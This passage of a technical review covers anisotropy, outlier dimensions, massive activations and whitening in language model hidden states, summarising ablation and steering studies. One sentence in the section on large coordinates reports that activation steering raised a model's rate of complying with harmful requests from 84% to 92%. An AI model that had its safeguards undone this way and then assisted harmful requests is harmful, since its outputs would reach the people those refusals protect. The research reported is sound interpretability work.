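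Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that Machina and Mercer attribute Pythia's low anisotropy to the absence of weight tying, since Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding tables. This is plausible for the last layer, where the hidden states are multiplied by the unembedding vectors. But untied weights don't prevent anisotropy in general, because Qwen3-8B also has them and its hidden states share a large offset.

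### From cause to use

Even if anisotropy is a side effect of Adam, an offset shared by all the unembedding vectors of an untied model does not change its predictions. The offset can still distort similarity measurements based on cosines between word vectors, which is why word-similarity scores jump under Coupled Adam.

In a tied model, the offset also enters at the input, where it could do harm. Lopardo and colleagues found that the early layers of the tied OLMo-1B were harder to translate into the model's final predictions than those of the untied version. At the input, the mismatch was 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. But this difference reflects tying as a whole, and the two runs also used different versions of the training data, so the offset's share is unknown.

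In experiments that vary the geometry, it is only loosely connected to performance. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the shared second moment in Coupled Adam by factors from 1/32 to 32, the Z(c) ratio of their 125-million-parameter models rose from 0.01 to 0.97, but the test loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. Training the embeddings with gradient descent instead gave smaller offsets than unscaled Coupled Adam and a slightly higher loss.

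Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models and found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix depended heavily on batch size and weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero). Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Pythia-14M gets worse late in training just as its effective rank drops, and earlier work attributed this to the drop. But when Kulkarni and colleagues trained a near-copy with a small batch on less data, its effective rank fell substantially and its loss didn't get worse. Low rank did seem to hurt when they stored the finished weights at lower precision, which degraded the models with the lowest effective rank the most.

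The origin of anisotropy does not show whether a trained model depends on it. A plain-language summary of *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* describes the narrow shape as "a trace of how training compresses language structure". Even if that is right, the trace can persist in the hidden states without any later layer depending on it. An accident of optimisation can also become indispensable, because the other parameters continue to train in its presence. For example, an attention head that has learned to rank keys by their component along the offset in its queries would fail without that offset, whatever produced it. Finding out what a model depends on requires changing the dominant directions and measuring the effect on its predictions.

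## What the dominant directions do inside the model

To test whether a model depends on its dominant directions, researchers ablate them, which means removing or altering them in the running model rather than in a saved copy of its hidden states. Two papers from 2021 ablated unusually large coordinates and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

### A conflict over outlier dimensions

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributes to the mean cosine in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They could do this because the cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. A few coordinates contributed most of the mean cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three accounted for 97% of it, and in layer 11 of XLNet, one accounted for 99.6%.

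They then set individual coordinates to zero in each of the last four layers, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have a correspondingly large effect on the output. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in the parameters instead. They counted a dimension as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and bias in the layer's final layer normalisation were both at least three standard deviations from the average. BERT-base has two, dimensions 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing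 the same to two random dimensions raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. In BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, disabling the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 28 points.

The two studies probably disturbed some of the same coordinates in BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single coordinate accounted for more than half of BERT's mean cosine similarity in every layer after the input. Kovaleva and colleagues found that dimension 308 had very large values in most layers, and that the vectors became much more uniform when they disabled the outliers.

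But Timkey and van Schijndel never altered more than one layer at once, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues altered all of them. Kovaleva and colleagues also tried disabling both dimensions in fewer of BERT's layers. Disabling them in the last layer alone did little, disabling them in the last two raised the loss to 2.67, and the damage grew as they included more layers.

The effect also varies by model. Kovaleva and colleagues found the weakest effect in a large version of GPT-2, where disabling one dimension throughout the model raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six together multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. The results differ most for XLNet, where disabling two dimensions in every layer raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4, but zeroing the coordinate that dominates cosine similarity in the last layer made almost no difference.

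These XLNet results are compatible even if they involve the same coordinate. Let hᵢ be coordinate i of the last hidden state, and eₜᵢ coordinate i of token t's unembedding vector. Zeroing hᵢ lowers the score of token t by hᵢeₜᵢ. If eₜᵢ is about the same for every token, all scores fall by about the same amount and the softmax output barely changes, provided that hᵢ times the differences in eₜᵢ is small. Coordinate 667 in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. This is large enough to dominate the cosine, but the coordinate's effect on the output depends on how much the unembedding vectors differ along it. Earlier layers apply different weights to the same coordinate, and it may matter a great deal there.

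Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled the two dimensions before fine-tuning BERT on a task, rather than afterwards. The model then lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task. So the trained network depends on its outlier dimensions, but it can learn to do without them.

### Constants and information

Both studies set coordinates to zero, which leaves open what the model lost. A coordinate's value has two parts:

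hᵢ = μᵢ + (hᵢ − μᵢ).

The mean μᵢ is the same for every token, so only the deviation from it can distinguish tokens or texts. Zeroing a coordinate removes both the mean and the deviation, while replacing it with its mean removes only the deviation. If zeroing ruins the model but mean replacement leaves it intact, then the later layers depend on the constant, much as a linear layer depends on its bias term, and don't use the coordinate for information about the text. If mean replacement also damages the model, the coordinate carries information that the model uses.

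A direction can therefore be indispensable to the model and still be useless to someone who wants to know what the text is about.

### Token frequency

In BERT, the outlier dimensions carry some information about token frequency. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the damage from disabling dimensions 308 and 381, then measured the activations in those dimensions on ordinary text. The size of the activations correlated with how often the token occurs in BERT's training data, much more than in randomly chosen dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, where disabling the dimension also did the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers, but the damage grew towards the last layers, so late in the network this dimension probably does more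 than record frequency.

Both dimensions also affect attention. Tokens with large outlier values, particularly the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, tended to receive attention from most other tokens. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers, this pattern vanished from the attention maps for an example sentence.

Three smaller BERT models were trained on altered data to test whether frequency causes the outliers. The first was trained on text with a separator token after every sentence. Disabling the model's worst outlier reduced its accuracy on the sentence-inference task from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second was trained with about a tenth as many separators, and disabling its worst outlier reduced accuracy more, from 79.2% to 47.4%. The third was trained on text in which random rare tokens replaced many of the common ones, and disabling its worst outlier reduced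 accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the skewed distribution of tokens contributes to the outliers, and that the separator is part of the effect. The third model's results support the claim about skew, although scrambling the text also made that model worse overall. The second model's results are evidence against a simple version of the separator claim, because that model saw far fewer separators but depended more on its outlier.

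Frequency plays a different role at the output of more recent models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median absolute value over 50,000 passages was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. They had each model predict the next token with all its outlier dimensions set to zero, then with only the outlier dimensions kept.

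| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Without outliers | Only outliers | Distinct tokens predicted, full → without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
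| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 → 1,821 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 → 8,539 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, removing the outliers made the predictions more varied, and keeping only the outliers made the models predict mostly very common tokens. Pythia-12B, for example, predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

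The outliers promote these tokens almost regardless of context. In passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States", they added about 5 to the score of "the", enough to multiply its odds by almost 150 against a token that gets no such boost. The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions outweighed the outliers. Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term in the scores. If a group of coordinates has nearly fixed values cᵢ, it adds roughly Σᵢcᵢeₜᵢ to the score of token t in every context, as an explicit output bias would. Such a bias is a sensible starting point for prediction because some tokens are far more common than others.

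BERT does the reverse, predicting common tokens more often when its outliers are missing. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model or the definition of an outlier. Their last-layer outliers mostly aren't outliers in earlier layers, so the two studies may well concern different mechanisms. The constant term also isn't universal. OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B have outlier dimensions, but together these dimensions add almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they favour.

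### Task information

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, give the clearest case of an outlier dimension that distinguishes between inputs. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each fine-tuned model, they picked the dimension with the highest variance and tried to classify inputs using only whether its value was above or below a threshold.

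In GPT-2, classifying with a threshold on this value worked almost as well as using the full model, with an average accuracy of 79.7% against 81.9%. In Pythia-410M, both methods scored 91.4% on one task, but on another the threshold scored 47.7% against the full model's 71.9%. The average drop was 14 points in BERT and 17 in RoBERTa. A constant could not produce these results, because a threshold can separate two classes only if the value differs between them.

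However, the models were measured after they had learned the task. Training a classifier pushes the two classes apart, which adds variance wherever they separate. In GPT-2, the existing outlier dimensions gained variance during this training. The result therefore shows that a model can encode a new distinction in an existing outlier dimension, but not that the dimension encoded it before training. The information was also not limited to the dimension with the highest variance. On one task, the fifth-largest outlier in BERT came within 0.6% of the full model's performance, while the largest fell about 22% short.

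### Massive activations

An outlier dimension has large values for many or most tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single enormous value in a fixed coordinate at one or a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as a value above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and hardly change until layer 30. By a standard definition of outlier dimensions, LLaMA2-7B has ten, and neither of these coordinates is among them.

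Sun and colleagues applied both zeroing and mean replacement, in the layer where the massive activations first appear:

| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

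The perplexity is for WikiText, and the accuracy is an average over five benchmarks. The models can't work without the massive activations, but they don't depend on how these vary from text to text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B varied by about 1% of its average.

The constant affects attention. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to put weight on some token even when none is relevant. In the layers after the massive activations appear in LLaMA2-7B, the dot products between queries and ordinary keys are mostly negative, while those with the keys of the massive tokens are slightly positive. The softmax therefore gives the massive tokens most of the weight, and the head adds a nearly fixed vector to the hidden state. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

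A near-constant signal can show up as a dominant principal component instead of a common offset. Suppose one token in a thousand, the first in its sequence, has the value 2,500 in some coordinate, while the rest have values near 0. The variance of that coordinate is about 0.001 × 2,500² = 6,250. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to only about 1,000. PCA would then put 86% of the variance on one component that does little more than separate first tokens from the rest, even though the other 999 of every 1,000 tokens are spread over the whole space.

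This probably accounts for part of the mid-network collapse that Li and Subramani found alongside huge activations in Qwen2.5. Timkey and van Schijndel had noticed that the dominant coordinates they identified responded strongly to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between tokens in the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

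Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the appearance of massive activations to one input coordinate of one feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model. When its value moves far enough in one direction, the feed-forward layer's output approaches a quadratic function of its input, built from a few columns of the output matrix. Those columns have very large entries in the coordinates where massive activations appear.

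### Whether models need massive activations

LLaMA2 depends on its massive activations, but not every model does. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of architectures and finds that suppressing massive activations is harmless in some of them.

A model may also be able to get the same constant from parameters added to its attention heads. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with an extra learned key and value in each head, which gave the heads a bias to attend to, and these models never developed massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that this change didn't prevent massive activations in some other architectures.

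*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one explanation for why massive activations arise. In a standard transformer, every layer reads from the hidden state and adds to it, and the model computes its prediction from the final hidden state. The hidden state is both a workspace and the place where the answer accumulates. If massive activations were a workaround for this double role, a model that kept the two functions separate should not develop them.

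Vemula's architecture carries two vectors per token. Layers can write to a scratch vector D and erase from it. They can only add to a protected vector C, which is the sole source of the final prediction:

C_ℓ = C_{ℓ−1} + c_ℓ P(D_ℓ).

Here c_ℓ is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and compared them with standard transformers and with transformers that normalise their queries and keys, which is known to reduce outliers. The table shows the results for the 290-million-parameter models. "Outlier size" is the average magnitude of the largest dimension divided by that of the median dimension. "Persistence" is the share of layers in which the same dimension is the largest. "Start-token concentration" is that dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens.

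| Vector | Outlier size | Persistence | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hidden state | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| With normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Protected vector C | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Protected vector C, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |
| Scratch vector D | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |

An outlier appeared in the protected vector, and it was more concentrated on the first token than the standard model's. A stronger penalty on writing to C made it even more persistent. The smaller model gave a similar result, with a concentration of 3.04. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read out their answer, and that these activations therefore probably serve a function.

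The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The standard 290-million-parameter model had a start-token concentration of 1.01, which means its outlier was about as large at the first token as elsewhere. The baseline therefore had no start-token outlier for the new architecture to rebuild. A concentration of 4.69 is also very small compared with LLaMA2-7B, where the values at the first token are thousands of times larger than usual.

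The outlier in C lies in the same dimension as the one in D. C could have copied it from D, since C accumulates D's contents through a map that starts as the identity. Ablating the outlier in C would test whether the model uses it there, but Vemula's evidence covers only its size and location. The normalised model matched the others in perplexity with a much smaller outlier and no concentration on the first token. This suggests that models of this size don't need a large outlier, though Vemula trained each configuration only once.

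### The mean direction and gate thresholds

Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the common offset itself. The feed-forward part of a layer, also called the MLP, has thousands of hidden units, which Tuomi calls gates. Each computes w·x + b from the normalised hidden state x, with its own weights w and bias b. A gate is open if the result is positive, and mostly suppresses its signal otherwise. If μ is the average of x over ordinary text, then

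w·x + b = (w·μ + b) + w·(x − μ).

The term in brackets is the gate's pre-activation for a token exactly at the mean. If it is well below zero, the gate stays closed unless a token's deviation from the mean raises the pre-activation enough to open it.

In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, a typical gate is open for about 8% of tokens, compared with 48% in an untrained copy. The bias parameters contribute almost nothing to this difference. In layer 10, the median contribution of the mean hidden state, w·μ, is −1.23, while the median bias, b, is −0.02. The mean's contribution is larger in magnitude than the bias for more than 99.9% of gates. In effect, the network uses a constant vector in its hidden states as a bias.

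To test this causally, Tuomi removed the component along the mean direction from the hidden states entering one layer. Tuomi left the first 16 tokens unchanged to keep attention sinks out of the experiment. In layer 10, the share of gates with an output above 0.5 rose from about 1% to almost 10%. Doubling the component closed gates. Removing an equally large component along a random direction had hardly any effect.

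Another experiment moved the component to a different direction without changing its size. In the table, KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions changed, with 0 meaning no change.

| New direction in layer 10 | Cosine with the original | Increase in share of gates above 0.5 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (component removed) | – | 0.085 | 0.52 |
| Original with its coordinates shuffled | 0.00 | 0.084 | 0.95 |
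| Random | 0.01 | 0.078 | 0.48 |
| Mean direction of layer 18 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

So the gates respond to this particular direction. The length of the hidden state alone isn't enough to keep them closed.

After the mean direction was removed from one layer, the later layers gradually restored it, because nearly all of them add a small amount along it. Removing it from all the measured layers from layer 6 onwards did far more damage, with a KL divergence of 4.38. Similarly, in the 2021 experiments, ablating one layer did little damage, while ablating all of them did a great deal.

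Removing the whole component removes both its constant part and its variation between tokens, so these ablations don't separate the two as cleanly as mean replacement would. But the component is fairly steady, with a standard deviation of about 12% of its mean in layer 8 of Phi-2. The mean direction does depend on the kind of text. The direction for one set of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with that for other prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with that for code. A component that is nearly constant within prose can therefore distinguish prose from code.

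Removing the component also opened gates in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen's gates have no bias parameter, so the mean is the only source of their resting level. Of the eight models whose weights Tuomi examined, only the two OPT models lacked the mechanism. Their hidden states carry a similar constant, but the layer normalisation bias almost exactly cancels its effect on the gates. OPT was also an exception in Macocco and colleagues' experiments, though they tested a larger model and a different layer.

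Centring a saved copy of the hidden states does not affect the model. But an explanation of the gates based only on centred states would omit the mean's contribution, which keeps most gates closed.

### Large coordinates as controls

*Embracing Anisotropy* makes the strongest case for reading individual large coordinates. Its experiments set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer after the input and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate reduced average accuracy across subjects from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B, below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing the tenth most damaging coordinate reduced it by only about 4 points in either model. Each subject had only 50 test questions, and picking the worst of thousands of coordinates on those same questions exaggerates the effect, so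 small drops like this mean little, but a fall of 51 points is far too large to be explained this way.

Average magnitude was a good guide to which coordinates matter. The 100 largest coordinates for a subject included 89% of the ten most damaging ones. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 2106 had its highest values on terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in a biology question, and coordinate 1046 responded to numbers and mathematical symbols.

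Coordinate 334 has a constant and a variable part. In the biology question, its value was 2,048 at the marker that begins the text, which looks like an ordinary massive activation. It was 324 at the next token, then between 130 and 147 at words such as "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular". The paper interprets the coordinate as detecting the text's subject, since the tokens where its value was highest were mostly biological terms in biology questions and mathematical terms in mathematics questions. But a coordinate that responded to content words, whatever their subject, would give much the same result, because the content words in a biology question are mostly about biology.

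The paper also used the large coordinates for steering. It subtracted the average hidden state for an undesired behaviour from the average for a desired one, and added this difference only in the coordinates with the largest magnitudes. In 34 of the 57 MMLU subjects, this gave higher accuracy than steering all coordinates. If the other 23 were all losses, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 9% of the time. When the goal was to make the model comply with harmful requests, the success rate rose from 84% to 92%.

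These gains don't depend on each coordinate having a clear meaning. Coordinates with large values tend to differ greatly between the two averages, so changing only those coordinates may keep most of the useful signal and discard noise from the rest.

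## What whitening does and what it leaves unchanged

Whitening usually rescales a saved copy of a model's vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas ablating a direction changes it.

### The algorithm

Given n vectors with d coordinates each, the standard procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ and subtract it from every vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all the vectors h.
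3. Decompose it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along them.
4. Rotate each centred vector onto the principal directions and divide coordinate i by √λᵢ. The result is z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(h − μ).

The covariance of the new vectors is Λ^(−1/2)UᵀΣUΛ^(−1/2), which equals the identity matrix.

This version is PCA whitening, but many other matrices give the same covariance. A matrix W whitens the data whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) show in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that every such matrix has the form W = QΣ^(−1/2), where Q is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase component analysis") sets Q to the identity, which is equivalent to doing PCA whitening and then rotating the vectors back towards their original axes. Cholesky whitening uses W = Lᵀ, where L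 is the lower triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ⁻¹.

For any of these choices, the dot product of two whitened vectors is

z·z′ = (h − μ)ᵀWᵀW(h′ − μ) = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ).

The rotation Q has dropped out. PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening therefore give exactly the same cosines, distances and nearest neighbours.

The choice between ZCA and PCA whitening matters to someone who reads individual coordinates. Kessy and colleagues prove that ZCA keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the centred originals, while PCA whitening concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few coordinates. They compared the methods on four measurements of 150 iris flowers. Under ZCA, each whitened coordinate had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 with the measurement it replaced. Under PCA whitening, the correlation was 0.01 for the third coordinate and 0.15 for the fourth.

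Two other variants divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and then whiten with the correlation matrix. They also satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, so they give the same cosines. The formulas for these two variants in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) omit the division. As printed, they would not whiten the data, which may be why some variants performed differently in the paper's comparison.

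Another version, which *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) lists under the name symmetric orthogonalisation, replaces Σ with the uncentred second moment M = Σ + μμᵀ, which changes more than the rotation. Multiplying uncentred vectors by M^(−1/2) gives them a new mean of length √(m/(1 + m)), where m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. This length is less than 1, while a typical vector has length √d, so the offset almost disappears from the cosines. The variance along the new mean also shrinks to 1/(1 + m), so differences between vectors in that direction almost disappear too. In Phi-2, where the standard deviation of the component along the original mean was about 12% of its average, m is at least 69, which leaves a variance of 1/70 or less.

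### A worked example

The stretched cloud from the earlier example has variances of 100 and 1 along its two axes. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, so the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

Whether whitening helps here depends on what the coordinates represent. If the first represents word frequency and the second represents the subject of the text, the raw cosine obscured a real difference between the two vectors. If the second coordinate is noise, the vectors could be two measurements of the same thing, and whitening makes them look unrelated. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because the covariance matrix is the same in both.

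When vectors have many dimensions, the combined effect of the small directions after whitening is large. A whitened vector's squared length averages d, with each direction contributing 1, so the leading k directions account for k/d of it. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that, across the image encoders tested, the leading directions, as many as the effective rank, carried 66 to 69% of the norm before whitening. For CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 768 dimensions and an effective rank of 95, their share of the squared length after whitening is 95/768, or 12%.

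### What stays the same and what changes

Whitening loses no information about an individual text if Σ has no zero eigenvalues and we keep μ and W. We can then recover the original vector as h = μ + W⁻¹z, so anything computable from h is also computable from z.

The same holds for linear classifiers. A classifier that scores a vector as w·h + b has a counterpart on the whitened vectors:

w·h + b = v·z + c, where v = (W⁻¹)ᵀw and c = b + w·μ.

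The two classifiers give every input the same score. If training minimises a loss that depends only on the scores, and the minimum is unique, training on h or z gives the same predictions.

A penalty on the weights breaks this equivalence. Classifiers often add a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss to discourage large weights. On whitened data, the penalty is

‖v‖² = wᵀΣw,

which is the variance of the classifier's scores. On raw data, using a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty discourages it. After whitening, a direction costs the same however little it originally varied.

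Ridge regression is least squares with this penalty. On the raw vectors, a penalty of strength α multiplies the unpenalised weight along principal direction i by λᵢ/(λᵢ + α). In the example with variances 100 and 1, and with α = 1, the weights keep 99% and 50% of their unpenalised values, whereas both keep 50% on whitened vectors.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) describe how least-squares weights move under gradient descent. Starting from zero, the weight along direction i covers a fraction 1 − exp(−λᵢt) of the distance to its final value by time t. In the example, at t = 0.05 the weight along the large direction has covered 99% of the distance and the weight along the small one 5%. If the small direction is noise, this is a good time to stop. On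 whitened data the two weights move at the same speed, so stopping early no longer favors the large direction.

Wadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Linear models trained on whitened data converged faster, but their best test accuracy was always lower. For small neural networks, a gap of about 20% remained even with ten times as many training examples as dimensions.

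Wadia and colleagues also counted how many numbers describing the training inputs can affect the trained model, for any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. With n examples in d dimensions, and n larger than d, the count is nd − (d² − d)/2 for raw data and at most (n − d)d for whitened data. The difference is d(d + 1)/2, the number of free entries in a d × d covariance matrix. They whiten with the uncentred second moment, which has the same number of free entries. Anyone who keeps W can reverse the whitening, but a model given only the whitened vectors has no access to the relative scale of the original data along different directions.

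Whitening changes cosines, distances and nearest neighbours. It also changes the direction of the difference between two class averages, which matters for probes and steering. Every direction now has a variance of 1, so principal component analysis can no longer rank directions by variance. Any remaining structure is in higher moments such as skewness, which Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) use in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* to find interpretable axes.

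### Milder and partial versions

In practice, people often whiten only partially. Each of the methods below centres the vectors and then multiplies the component along each principal direction by a factor. The last column gives the cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) in the worked example.

| Method | Factor for a direction with variance λ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Centring alone | 1 | 0.98 |
| Half-strength whitening | λ^(−1/4) | 0.82 |
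| Whitening with ε = 1 added to each variance | 1/√(λ + 1) | 0.33 |
| Full whitening | 1/√λ | 0 |
| Removing the top direction | 0 for the top direction, 1 for the rest | −1 |
| Whitening, keeping only the top direction | 1/√λ for the top direction, 0 for the rest | 1 |

The same two vectors can end up identical, opposite or anything in between. The methods embody different guesses about where the noise is.

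Centring is enough when the only problem is a common offset. It would reduce anisotropy a lot in OPT-6.7B, but much less in Qwen3-8B, where two directions account for almost all the variance.

Mu and Viswanath's "all-but-the-top" method subtracts the mean from all the word vectors in the vocabulary, finds the principal components, and removes each vector's projection onto the top D. They recommend setting D to about 1% of the number of dimensions, and used 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe, both with 300 dimensions. This raised the Z(c) ratio from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. They call the method counter-intuitive, because denoising usually discards the weakest directions. Unlike whitening, it isn't reversible, because it deletes D directions and the information they hold about word frequency.

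The method's last step, as printed, projects the uncentred vector, which puts a constant offset back into the directions the step was meant to clear. Projecting the centred vector avoids this. The rule of thumb for how many directions to remove comes from static word vectors. On Qwen3-8B's hidden states, it would remove about 41, far more than the two that dominate.

Whitening can also be combined with keeping only the leading components, on the assumption that the directions with the most variance are the useful ones. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) chooses training examples this way, using a method proposed by Su and colleagues in 2021. It whitens the vectors with PCA and keeps the first β coordinates, which makes them isotropic and reduces their dimension. The discarded directions have the least variance, so full whitening would have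 magnified them most.

A gentler option is to add a constant ε to every variance before taking the square root. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) applies this to ZCA whitening for code search, under the name Soft-ZCA. No direction can then grow by more than a factor of 1/√ε. This whitens directions with variance far above ε almost fully and preserves the relative sizes of those far below it. Half-strength whitening instead compresses all the variances, so a ratio of 100 between two of them becomes a ratio of 10.

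### Too few vectors

The smallest eigenvalues are the hardest to estimate, and whitening divides by their square roots. Suppose the true distribution is already white, with a variance of 1 in every direction. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from n independent vectors spread over roughly the range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,664 vectors, they range from 0.14 to 2.6. Whitening new vectors with this estimate makes their variance uneven, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 depending on the direction.

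In this case, keeping every estimated eigenvalue within 10% of its true value takes about 420 vectors per dimension, or 1.7 million vectors for 4,096 dimensions. The number of tokens needed is higher because hidden states from the same text resemble each other.

Forooghi and colleagues whitened 4,096-dimensional Llama sentence vectors from seven data sets, which ranged from 1,513 to 10,664 samples. Two of the data sets had fewer samples than the vectors had dimensions. They found that whitening lowers classification accuracy, most of all in the 4,096-dimensional models. Poor covariance estimates from so few samples may account for part of that pattern.

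When the number of vectors n is no larger than the dimension d, the sample covariance has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Kessy and colleagues recommend a regularised estimate in this case. Software that whitens only the directions with non-zero variance will still run, but its output is not useful. If the n vectors are linearly independent, whitening turns them into the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Every pair then has a cosine of −1/(n − 1), whatever the texts were, and each vector is equally close to all the others. As a result, when Wadia and colleagues whitened their training and test images together and had fewer images than dimensions, their models classified at chance level.

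### Isotropic for which distribution

A mean and a covariance are averages over some distribution, so vectors that are isotropic under one distribution usually aren't under another. Whitening a table of word embeddings therefore requires choosing how much weight to give each word. A plain average over the table weights "the" and "isotropy" equally, though Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) note in *Zipfian Whitening* that "the" is more than a million times as common in English text.

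Zipfian whitening weights each word by its frequency p(w). The mean becomes Σp(w)w, and the covariance weights each centred word vector by p(w). The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The method is named after Zipf's law, which describes how unequal word frequencies are.

Suppose, for example, that ten frequent words make up half of all text and have the value 3 along some direction, while 990 rare words make up the other half and have the value 0. If every word counts equally, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.3. Whitening then puts the frequent words at 9.95 and the rare words at −0.1, so this direction dominates the frequent words' vectors. If words count by frequency, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1.5, and whitening puts the frequent words at 1 and the rare words at −1.

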